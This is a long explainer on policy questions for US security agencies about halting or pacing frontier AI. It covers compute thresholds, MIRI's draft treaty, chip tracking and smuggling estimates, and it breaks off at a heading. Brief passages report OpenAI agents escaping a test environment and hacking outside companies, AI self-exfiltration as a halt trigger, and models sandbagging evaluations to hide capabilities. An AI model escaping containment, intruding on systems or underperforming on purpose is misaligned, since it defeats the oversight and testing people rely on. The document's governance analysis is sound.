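# Research questions for US national security agencies on halting dangerous AI and negotiating international AI agreements

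## What national security agencies are being asked to find out

A halt on dangerous AI would be an enforced stop to developing and deploying the most capable AI systems, lasting anywhere from months to decades. No country has ordered one. To order a halt or agree on one with rivals, a government would need to know where the specialized AI chips are, what their owners use them for, how capable foreign AI systems have become, and whether a country that promised to stop has done so. Governments mostly lack this knowledge. Universities and think tanks can supply some of it, but the rest depends on satellites, spies, intercepted communications and classified files, so some researchers now address their questions to the US national security agencies.

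In May 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) listed about 400 such questions. Barnett and Scher wrote it for the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI was founded in 2000 and worked for years on alignment, the technical problem of giving AI systems goals that people can live with, before beginning to shift toward policy in 2023. The agenda gives the team's views, not those of MIRI as a whole. Barnett and Scher expect that AI far smarter than people would, by default, escape human control and probably cause human extinction. Readers who reject that forecast can still use much of the list, because many of the questions are factual ones about chips, spies and data centers.

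Barnett and Scher tag some questions by who could best answer them. The tag GOV marks projects "best suited to the people inside the US Government", and three of these show why access matters:

- How should governments respond to a suspected violation of an AI agreement? Most of the relevant expertise sits inside the government.
- Can an outsider tell what a data center's chips are doing, for instance by monitoring the nearby power grid? The job a set of chips is doing is its workload, and learning to read it from outside may take surveillance equipment or help from other countries.
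- How often have states sabotaged each other's military and private projects, in war and in peace? Much of the record is probably classified, so an independent historian could work for years and miss the cases that matter.

### How a frontier model is trained and run

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are random before training. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, a program feeds the model text, the model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the program adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Then, in post-training, developers adjust the weights further with chosen examples and with exercises in which the program reinforces whatever led to a good answer. Running the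 finished model is called inference. During inference, the weights stay fixed, and chips use them to generate an answer to a user's request, one token at a time.

Training and running a model both consist of arithmetic, which people in the field count in FLOP (floating-point operations), each a single addition or multiplication. For a model that uses all its weights on every token, a common rule of thumb is six FLOP per weight per token in training and two in inference. Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 475 years, and ten thousand such chips would need about 17 days. A thousand-token answer from the finished model requires only 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which is half a second of work for one of those chips, though memory limits make real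 systems slower.

Building a frontier model is hard to hide because it takes a large number of chips working together for weeks. Copying the weights avoids the expense of building the model, so a thief gets it for almost nothing. So does anyone who downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights.

Controls on AI therefore usually target compute, the computing power used to build or run AI systems. Barnett and Scher, drawing on earlier work by Sastry and colleagues, give four reasons: outsiders can detect chips in large numbers, advanced training needs many of them, they are easy to count, and a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them. The other ingredients are harder to control. For example, someone can memorize a training method and take it elsewhere.

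Controls on compute may not work indefinitely. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method, lets developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed limit on chips allows more capable models each year. Developers may learn to spread training across scattered sites, and a country shut out of the supply chain may build its own. Barnett and Scher also raise the possibility that a little post-training could make an existing model dangerous. Even very small amounts of compute would then need monitoring, and the arithmetic above would no longer apply. They treat the viability of compute controls as an open question, and say that priorities across the field would have to shift substantially if the controls were not viable.

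### Four scenarios, as MIRI's team rates them

Barnett and Scher group their questions by four possible futures. In the one they favor, Off Switch and Halt, countries first build an off switch, the technical, legal and institutional means of carrying out a halt. Building it would not commit any country to using it. A halt might then begin with an emergency, such as an AI system copying itself out of its developer's control, continue as a pause of months or years while governments work out a more durable arrangement, and then become a moratorium that could last decades. Some AI, including narrow systems for biology and medicine, would keep running throughout.

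In the US National Project, the US government takes over or closely directs domestic AI development and races to build superintelligence before China, hoping to gain a large enough lead to dictate terms to everyone else. The authors oppose this but discuss it because prominent people take it seriously. They name Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Light-Touch roughly continues the situation of May 2025, with companies in charge and the government mostly staying out. Under Threat of Sabotage, the United States and China each hold back because the other would wreck any project that went too far.

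The paper rates each future on four dangers. Loss of control means AI systems disempowering humanity, and misuse means people doing catastrophic harm with AI, for example by making biological weapons. War means war between great powers, and lock-in means the world getting stuck with something bad, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
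|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are judgments. MIRI says in its summary that they are based on the team's analysis of the scenarios, and no survey or model supports them. Each rating also assumes that the scenario comes about as described, which makes the top row look better. A halt that works carries little risk of war, but if a government tried for one and a major power refused to join or hid a data center, forcing that power to comply might look a lot like the bottom row. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks of a halt, but the ratings don't reflect that difficulty. The two "High" ratings for loss of control rest on Barnett and Scher's belief that alignment is hard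 and may take decades. Someone who thinks it is merely an engineering problem would lower both, which would remove much of the case for the top row.

### What the answers would be for

The authors concede that the political will for a halt does not exist, so their main request is for the option to halt, with the halt itself to follow. They argue that even people unworried about rogue AI should want this option, since the same monitoring would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. They admit that someone could abuse an off switch for authoritarian ends, and rely on careful design and shared enforcement to prevent this.

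In July 2026 a much larger group, made up of employees of frontier AI companies, made a milder request in a short statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version carried 1,171 names, and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison gives the figure as 1,324. The signers believe that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, with AI systems designing and building better AI systems. They fear that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and the world has no means of slowing everyone together. The signers therefore want the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

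It helped that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI paused its model training in response, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterward that the rate of AI development might need pacing. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organized the statement. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI and Anthropic later backed it as companies and that the signers were not asking for a stop.

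Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and the vagueness let people with rather different aims sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival requires coordinating to slow it. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary, and hoped the companies would start designing the coordination mechanisms themselves.

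The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, then tried to describe what pacing would involve. It found the claim about automation uncertain but supported by evidence. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation will come in 2028, and a simple forecast by the research organization METR has AI doing over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. In IFP's judgment, the claims that automation is dangerous and that pacing is the remedy rest more on qualitative argument. IFP warns against deciding lightly to slow frontier AI development, because doing so could reduce economic growth and delay cures for disease.

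IFP's version of pacing is conditional. Analysts would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff out of that work. Those resources would go toward spreading existing AI more widely, through inference and new applications, or toward making further automation safer, by improving the models or strengthening society's defenses against them. AI could still improve much faster than it does now. The release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos marked a jump in cyberattack ability, and IFP says pacing might mean only that a jump of that size doesn't happen every day. In the meantime, IFP recommends 23 preparatory measures, partly because they would be useful even if the danger never arrives. One is to use the existing US-China dialogue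 on AI to draft risk guidelines. IFP also fears that an unprepared government might respond badly to a scare, for example with a blanket ban on new data centers.

Others have reached similar conclusions. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports Anthropic's call for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. In his newsletter *Import AI 473*, Clark summarizes a paper from the research organization RAND on how the United States should secure geopolitical advantage. The paper recommends spending money now to keep options open, because so much about the next phase of AI is unknown.

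President Trump has been the most powerful opponent of a slowdown. On September 12, 2026, Amodei said the industry should slow down so safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. Asked about this the next day, Trump said that the United States leads China and that he wants to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins." Superville and Tang (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, describe him as worried about losing the American lead and convinced that winning would help with the risks. He accepted the need for some regulation but gave no specifics, and he attributed the warnings to unnamed "negative forces". Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, writes that Trump and his allies regard the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving.

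The president's argument is strong against the United States slowing down alone, and the employees who signed the July statement partly concede this when they describe the pressure on each country not to slow down first. The argument is much weaker against a slowdown that binds China equally. But that reply works only if the United States could tell whether China was complying, which depends on what its intelligence agencies can detect.

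### Questions that matter whoever is right

Some of the 400 questions matter only to people with a particular plan, such as how to maintain a decades-long moratorium through changes of government, or how to merge American AI companies into one project in order to race. A smaller set matters whatever the plan. Barnett and Scher's chart of priorities marks several questions as relevant to all four of their scenarios, including how much compute frontier systems require, how to forecast what models will be able to do, and how to measure the US lead.

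The clearest example is the size of the US lead over China in AI. According to Barnett and Scher, a large lead would let the United States pause at home first and use the time to negotiate, while a small one would require China to stop at the same time. IFP wants to extend the lead to gain time and leverage over foreign competitors, and Trump wants to keep it. All of them need a reliable estimate of the lead in months, but testing Chinese models may not provide one because a developer can make its model underperform on purpose.

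Every approach also requires a count of AI chips. A halt has to cover them, an agreement on pacing has to account for any that a signatory could use to cheat, and a government determined to win the AI race wants to know how many have reached China despite export controls.

Knowing what the chips are doing matters for pacing as well as for a halt, and pacing could be harder to check. An idle data center draws little power, but under IFP's scheme the machines would stay busy serving customers and running safety research. An inspector would have to tell those workloads apart from forbidden ones on the same hardware. IFP thinks the US government may already be able to enforce limits at home through the threat of legal action, but it expects limits between countries to need stronger verification, meaning ways to check that a party is doing what it promised.

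Theft of model weights would also hurt every plan. It gives a rival the product of a training run, which erases part of a lead and adds another party that any agreement must cover. Barnett and Scher judged in 2025 that AI companies fell far short of the security needed to stop a determined state. They also note that very tight security could make deterrence by sabotage less stable, because such deterrence works only if rivals can see into each other's projects.

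### Which agency holds which piece

No single agency could answer all these questions. IFP proposes dividing them among agencies in a way that builds on what each already does. Most of the work described below is a proposal rather than a current duty.

The Department of Commerce would lead on frontier AI. It houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, along with the bureau that runs export controls on chips and the office with the government's best semiconductor expertise. CAISI would supply technical judgment to the other agencies. IFP wants it to have 184 staff, some of them working inside the AI companies, at least $84 million a year, and a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official.

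Intelligence agencies are responsible for learning about foreign AI projects. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) hunts foreign spies in the United States. IFP proposes putting people from all three in one building, under common leadership, to work on Chinese technology. Their targets would include regulators, laboratory executives, research leads and chip companies. The three agencies would also help American AI companies catch people, or AI agents, trying to steal their work. Technology analysts at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite imagery, would get access to the raw intercepts and reports from human sources. An analyst who saw an unexplained building could then check it against the other agencies' intelligence.

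The Department of War, which includes the NSA, would help AI companies defend their networks and work with CAISI and the intelligence agencies on guidelines for protecting model weights. The NSA would also tell CAISI how much AI models help with its own codebreaking, which no public test can measure. IFP's plan names the Department of Energy as a CAISI partner. The department runs the national laboratories, which have supercomputers and nuclear weapons expertise.

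Even with these roles settled, questions such as how to infer a workload from the power grid would involve several of them. Answering that one takes imagery, intercepts and engineers with first-hand knowledge of training runs. Most of those engineers work for the AI companies, and IFP advises the intelligence agencies to hire private specialists on contract.

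## Which AI activities would have to stop

An order to stop "dangerous AI" would be too vague for an inspector to check. Inspectors need a rule they can apply while the chips are still running, and inspectors from rival countries must reach the same result when they apply it to the same chips. The chips' owner also needs the rule to know what is still legal. Barnett and Scher ask in their agenda which compute governments would have to monitor once a halt began, and nobody can answer that without first deciding what the halt forbids.

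*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, contains a draft of a possible treaty, and its definitions show how hard it is to specify which activities must stop. It defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability no inspector could safely test for. It defines "dangerous AI activities" as those that substantially raise the risk of someone creating such a system, including early steps toward it, and two governments could argue indefinitely about which activities qualify. The draft therefore relies on numerical limits. If a developer exceeds them without permission, the parties assume that it is trying to build superintelligence, whatever its stated purpose.

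### Five activities and the controls that reach them

Large training runs are the obvious activity to stop, since they produce the most capable models. Post-training an existing model takes far less compute but can still add a lot of ability. A developer can also get more out of a finished model by using more compute at run time, either to let it reason for longer or to run many copies together. Automated AI research depends heavily on run-time compute, because AI agents write code, launch experiments and read the results, and much of that work is ordinary inference. Publishing training methods is another candidate, because a published method makes everyone's next model cheaper and nobody can take it back.

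*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sorts controls by whether they restrict training, post-training or inference. The distinction matters because a cap on training does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists. The table lists some of the paper's controls for each activity, with its grade for how ready the technology is. "High" means there is no technical hurdle, "medium" means real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means there is no working prototype or important details remain undefined.

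| Activity | Controls that would restrict it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Limits on training compute | High |
| | Chips that can run models but not train them efficiently | Medium |
| Post-training of existing models | Limits on open release of weights | High |
| | Models that resist further training | Low |
| Heavy use at run time | Access for a limited set of users only | High |
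| | Models that run only on specific hardware | Low |
| Automated AI research | Rules of conduct telling models to refuse such work | High |
| New methods and their publication | Bans on named lines of research | Medium |
| | Protection of companies' training secrets | Medium |

The grades cover only technology, and some make a control look better than it is. A compute limit gets a "high" because setting the limit takes no engineering, but enforcing it requires chip tracking and inspections. The "high" for rules of conduct is harder to accept, because a written rule against doing AI research restrains only a model that follows it, and anyone who holds the weights can try to train the model to stop refusing.

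The activities a halt must cover also depend on when it starts. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system, because their limits apply mainly to training and controls on inference would be more invasive. Stopping that early was a more realistic hope in 2025. IFP reports that Anthropic's models now significantly outperform people, given the same fixed time, on a research task about speeding up AI training. If models like these count as dangerous, a halt that began now would have to restrict how people run them. Barnett and colleagues' plan for such a late start, Last-minute Wake-up, begins with an emergency response, followed by worldwide monitoring of compute. It could extend to post-training, inference and, in the worst case, consumer computers.

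Their other new plan, a moratorium on producing advanced AI chips, avoids most of the definitional trouble because nobody would need to decide which workloads are dangerous. Rival states could check compliance fairly easily, for example through satellite imagery and electricity use. But existing chips would keep running, and the stock was growing fast when they wrote. They cite forecasts of a tenfold increase in two years and a hundredfold increase by 2030, so each year of delay makes the plan weaker. The moratorium would also halt production of chips meant for harmless work.

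### The numbers in MIRI's draft

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Post-training would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP, which would also apply to any further training of models that existed before the agreement. To stop developers from lowering their count by switching to less precise arithmetic, the draft counts either total operations or their standard 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

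Existing laws set much higher compute thresholds and impose milder consequences. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any later fine-tuning by the developer.

| Rule | Training compute | What follows above the line |
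|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, monitored limit | 10²² FLOP | Approval, monitoring, approved methods only |
| MIRI draft, post-training limit | 10²³ FLOP | Prohibition |
| MIRI draft, strict limit | 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibition |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Duties on risk assessment, incident reporting and security |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Duties on transparency and incident reporting |

MIRI's ban thus starts at a hundredth of the compute that brings a model under California's law. It would cover the hypothetical 100-billion-weight model from the previous section, which at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP is six times over the limit. It would also cover new training runs the size of two existing open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and they describe their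 numbers as guesses that need more study. Other proposals for international agreements put the strict limit anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). This thousandfold range suggests that there is little evidence for any particular number.

The draft also limits the chips anyone may keep outside monitored facilities to the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs up to 989 trillion operations a second. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, share a connection faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on a job. A separate cap on the cluster's memory is meant to make it harder to spread an illegal run over many small sites.

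The cluster limit should make a large illegal run on unmonitored chips too slow to be worth trying. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip assumed in the previous section, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit is weaker for post-training, because the same chips would take only 18 days to pass the point where monitoring should begin and six months to pass the 10²³ ceiling. It hardly constrains inference. Ignoring memory limits, those 16 chips could run a 100-billion-weight model at 32,000 tokens a second, enough to keep several hundred AI agents working at once.

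### How a fixed limit loses force

A compute limit is a stand-in for a capability, and algorithmic progress keeps changing how much capability a given amount of compute buys. Suppose that reaching some capability takes C₀ FLOP today and that the requirement halves every h months. After t months it is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

If a capability initially requires C₀ = 10²⁶ FLOP and that requirement halves every h = 8 months, it falls to an eighth, or 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP, after two years. It drops below the EU's threshold after about 27 months and below MIRI's strict limit after about 53. From then on, a developer could reach the capability without exceeding that limit.

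The eight-month figure is illustrative, though it is close to the usual estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a set level of performance halves every 8 months. Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that progress was about fourfold a year, which is a halving time of 6 months. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates about threefold a year, or a halving time of 7½ months. The three agree less than they seem to, because *The Price of Progress* bases its estimate on the falling price of running models on benchmarks, not the cost of training them.

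A small experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) suggests a slower pace. Patel and Han trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 44 in six years, halving it roughly every 13 months. But these runs used a hundred-thousandth of the compute that MIRI's draft would allow, and Patel and Han think the main value of new designs was to make much larger runs possible.

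Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP, the requirement after two years would be about 6 × 10²⁴ if h is 6 months and 2.8 × 10²⁵ if h is 13 months. A regulator could handle this uncertainty by revising the limit about once a year. If automated research cut h to two months, the requirement after two years would be 2.4 × 10²², and annual revision would be far too slow.

Lowering the limit also makes it harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues assume threefold progress a year, and point out that the largest cluster a government can safely leave unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. A limit of sixteen H100s would fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. Within three years, a single chip would exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as limits fall, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. Leaving the limit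 unchanged, however, shortens breakout time, the time a cheater needs to complete a forbidden project.

Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A fixed compute threshold like California's therefore covers more and more models, while the capability that worried its drafters becomes achievable with less compute than the threshold.

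### What the fall in pretraining loss means

In November 2026, OpenAI published data that might show progress speeding up. The measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text before any post-training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. Pretraining loss is the average over every token in the test text, and a lower loss means better predictions.

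In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined the figures for METR. The figures cover 13 base models, tested on part of OpenAI's own code that the company had held back from training. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The typical (geometric mean) probability a model gave to the correct next token used to rise by about 2% a year, and now rises by about 17%.

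Dividing h by seven would be a mistake, because the formula concerns the compute needed for a fixed capability, while OpenAI's chart shows loss by date and so does not distinguish a bigger training run from a better method. Raschka would like to see the chart redrawn against training FLOP. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and extra compute within a few months. If so, the steep slope shows the company catching up and may not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but notes that OpenAI admits the test text was small.

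The question matters a great deal for a halt, and it looks answerable. Answering it would require the training compute for each of the 13 models and the same data from other companies, which CAISI could request in confidence. If the loss for a given amount of compute has been falling faster since February, then h has probably shortened and any fixed limit will become ineffective sooner than the usual estimates imply.

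### Limits that don't count compute

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the data to propose a different kind of limit. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that companies should compare their models by pretraining loss and use it in shared safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how this would work: each company would promise not to cross a given limit, based on loss and other measurements, until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached some milestone. Loss has one clear advantage over compute, which is that it measures the result of pretraining, so the limit would still apply to a model trained with a more efficient method.

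A limit on pretraining loss doesn't account for post-training, however. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives them capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a program rewards successful answers, so a loss limit would have treated the two models alike. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, regards this gap as a drawback that any complete system would have to fix. A company held back on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and might use the waiting time to find better training methods. Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because their models divide text into tokens differently and OpenAI's test text is private code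 that its rivals don't have.

Capability thresholds are based on the dangerous things a model can do. A government might, for instance, require a developer to stop once its model can copy itself and keep running without human help. Such a rule still works as methods improve, and it doesn't restrict large but harmless models. But testing may come too late: the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 ran on unreleased models, which a rule requiring tests before release would not yet have covered. Testing during training would help, but it can only find a capability the model already has, and a model may hide that capability by underperforming on purpose.

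IFP's if-then thresholds apply specifically to automated AI research. IFP argues that they could win over people who disagree about the danger. This seems right, because someone who thinks AI will never speed up research very much gives up little by accepting a limit they expect nobody to reach. But IFP leaves open whether the threshold should depend on the speed of progress or the kind of research, and both options have problems. Anthropic's benchmarking suggested that its Mythos models had set a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no speedup as of August 2026. The same speed threshold could have been crossed or not, depending on which benchmarking the government used.

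The threshold could instead depend on how much of the research AI does. In an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models achieved a 97% improvement in performance, compared with 23% for two human researchers with similar time. This threshold would flag such highly automated research, even though IFP wants companies to move their staff and chips to exactly this kind of work. Exempting safety research would solve that problem, but a company could then describe a great deal of ordinary model improvement as safety work.

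The remaining option is to ban research by subject, which MIRI's draft does in addition to limiting compute. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think a halt requires it. The ban is meant to lengthen h in the formula and to prevent sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, a gain that would normally take about two years.

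The transformer is also an example of what a list would miss. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 in a paper about machine translation, the sort of specific application that the draft is meant to protect. An official reading the proposal in advance would probably have approved it. A ban limited to new model designs would also miss work on data. In Patel and Han's experiment, most of the gain came from collecting and filtering text, which seems more like routine work than dangerous science. MIRI's draft closes that gap by covering data curation and data generation, but this brings many more people under the ban.

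The approved list for medium-sized training runs is easier to enforce because an inspector only has to check whether an unfamiliar technique is on the list, not judge whether it is dangerous. An unlisted technique suggests that someone has been doing forbidden research. The drawback is that harmless improvements also have to wait for approval.

### Whether a broad definition would stop useful AI

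The draft's definition of AI is so broad that it might cover spellcheckers and image recognition, and Scher and colleagues concede it may be too broad. They err in that direction because, if an agreement covered only machine learning, researchers could look for another route to superintelligence that fell outside the definition and might need far fewer chips.

A system that counts as AI under the draft's broad definition is still legal if it stays within the limits, so the breadth does less harm than it first appears. Existing models could keep running, and the draft would exempt specific applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to restrict. Most ordinary customization would also remain legal. A hospital could train a 100-billion-weight model on about 17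 billion tokens of medical text before it needed approval, assuming six FLOP per weight per token. The same allowance reduces safety, because it would also let a terrorist group fine-tune an open-weight model on a much smaller amount of text about pathogens.

These replies are weaker when the benefit depends on a more capable general model. IFP worries about delaying economic growth and cures, but nobody knows how much of either could come from existing models and specialized tools. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up some beneficial capabilities, and consider the loss justified to avoid a risk of extinction. Someone who puts that risk near zero will find this tradeoff absurd. IFP's narrower scheme would reduce the loss, partly by steering resources toward applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

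Barnett and colleagues also give a reason to act early that doesn't depend on expecting extinction. If governments wait until dangerous models are in wide use, they will have to control who runs them and perhaps monitor personal computers, which would interfere with far more legitimate work than limits on a few large training runs would. This reasoning holds only if governments will eventually want to stop something. Anyone who accepts that has a reason to prefer narrow limits early, even if they doubt MIRI's numbers.

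## Finding the chips

Inspectors can enforce a limit on training only on the chips they know about. Open sources already show where many of these chips are. Epoch AI's staff compile a public database of AI data centers from news reports, permits and commercial satellite images. Epoch AI estimates that on December 3, 2026 the database covered 46% of the AI compute in use worldwide. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 30% to 79%, partly because the world total is also an estimate. Coverage was much lower in April 2025, when *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) listed over 500 systems but covered only 10–20% of capacity.

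The 46% depends on what Epoch AI tried to list as well as what it could find, so it isn't a detection rate. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later and hasn't tried to list every small one, which accounts for much of the missing half. But it learns of many sites from company announcements and permit filings, which a secret project would not supply. A government would probably find far more than 46% of the compute on its own territory, where it can demand records. It's unknown how much it would find in a country that was hiding compute.

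These counts are usually in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a given set of chips in rated speed.

### Production, sales and customs records

The best place to count chips is the factory. Besides TSMC, Koopmanschap and Barten point to SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the three makers of high-bandwidth memory for AI chips, and to the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A government with access to these companies' records could compare the number of chips made with the numbers sold and declared. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to tracking shipments this way.

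Outsiders don't have those records, so Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's and AMD's chip sales from their revenue. Nvidia discloses that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among them and work out who bought the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that this kind of accounting traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them. The other 4.5 million belong to Chinese companies, smaller firms and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they use as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

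A company that bought 100,000 chips may have spread them over a dozen buildings, so knowing who owns the chips isn't enough to locate them. But sales records can cover chips that inspectors can't reach. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that even classified government programs probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also using records from companies that supply other data center equipment, because AI chips are only one of many specialized components.

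Customs records are less useful because they cover only the shipments that traders declare, and a chip exported legally to one country may then be moved to another without any paperwork.

### Smuggled chips and China's own output

MIRI's draft agreement estimates that 100,000 to 1 million H100s had been smuggled into China by late 2025. The tenfold range suggests that people outside government know little about the true number. The draft proposes monitoring resale markets and the chip repair trade, and running sting operations in which officials pose as buyers or sellers. Stings are mainly a tool for domestic police, because a foreign government that ran one in China would violate Chinese sovereignty.

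China's own output is easier to estimate. By the end of March 2026, Huawei, the country's largest AI chip developer, had sold about 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). The paper rates a 910C at 0.76 of an H100, so the 910Cs equal about 690,000 H100s. If the high estimate of smuggling is right, smugglers have brought in more computing power than Huawei has sold as 910Cs.

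Huawei also produces far less compute than Nvidia. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts its total output at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that this share, under 4% in 2026, could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, Epoch AI calculates that its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

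The United States and its allies can therefore do a lot to limit how fast China's stock of chips grows, but they are less able to account for the chips China already has. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, so American sales records cover a shrinking share of that stock.

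Legal chip sales to China add to its computing power, but they also create a record of the buyer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. IFP wants to close gaps in the export controls and have the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs them, track where American chips are sold.

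Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian-language summary of South China Morning Post reporting, puts China's remote access at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says that cloud providers don't publish the figure or, as far as its author knows, share it with the US government. Rented chips make it harder to estimate the American lead, but in a halt they would be among the easiest to deal with, because many belong to American companies that Washington can order to cut off a customer.

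### Satellite images and the Horinger estimate

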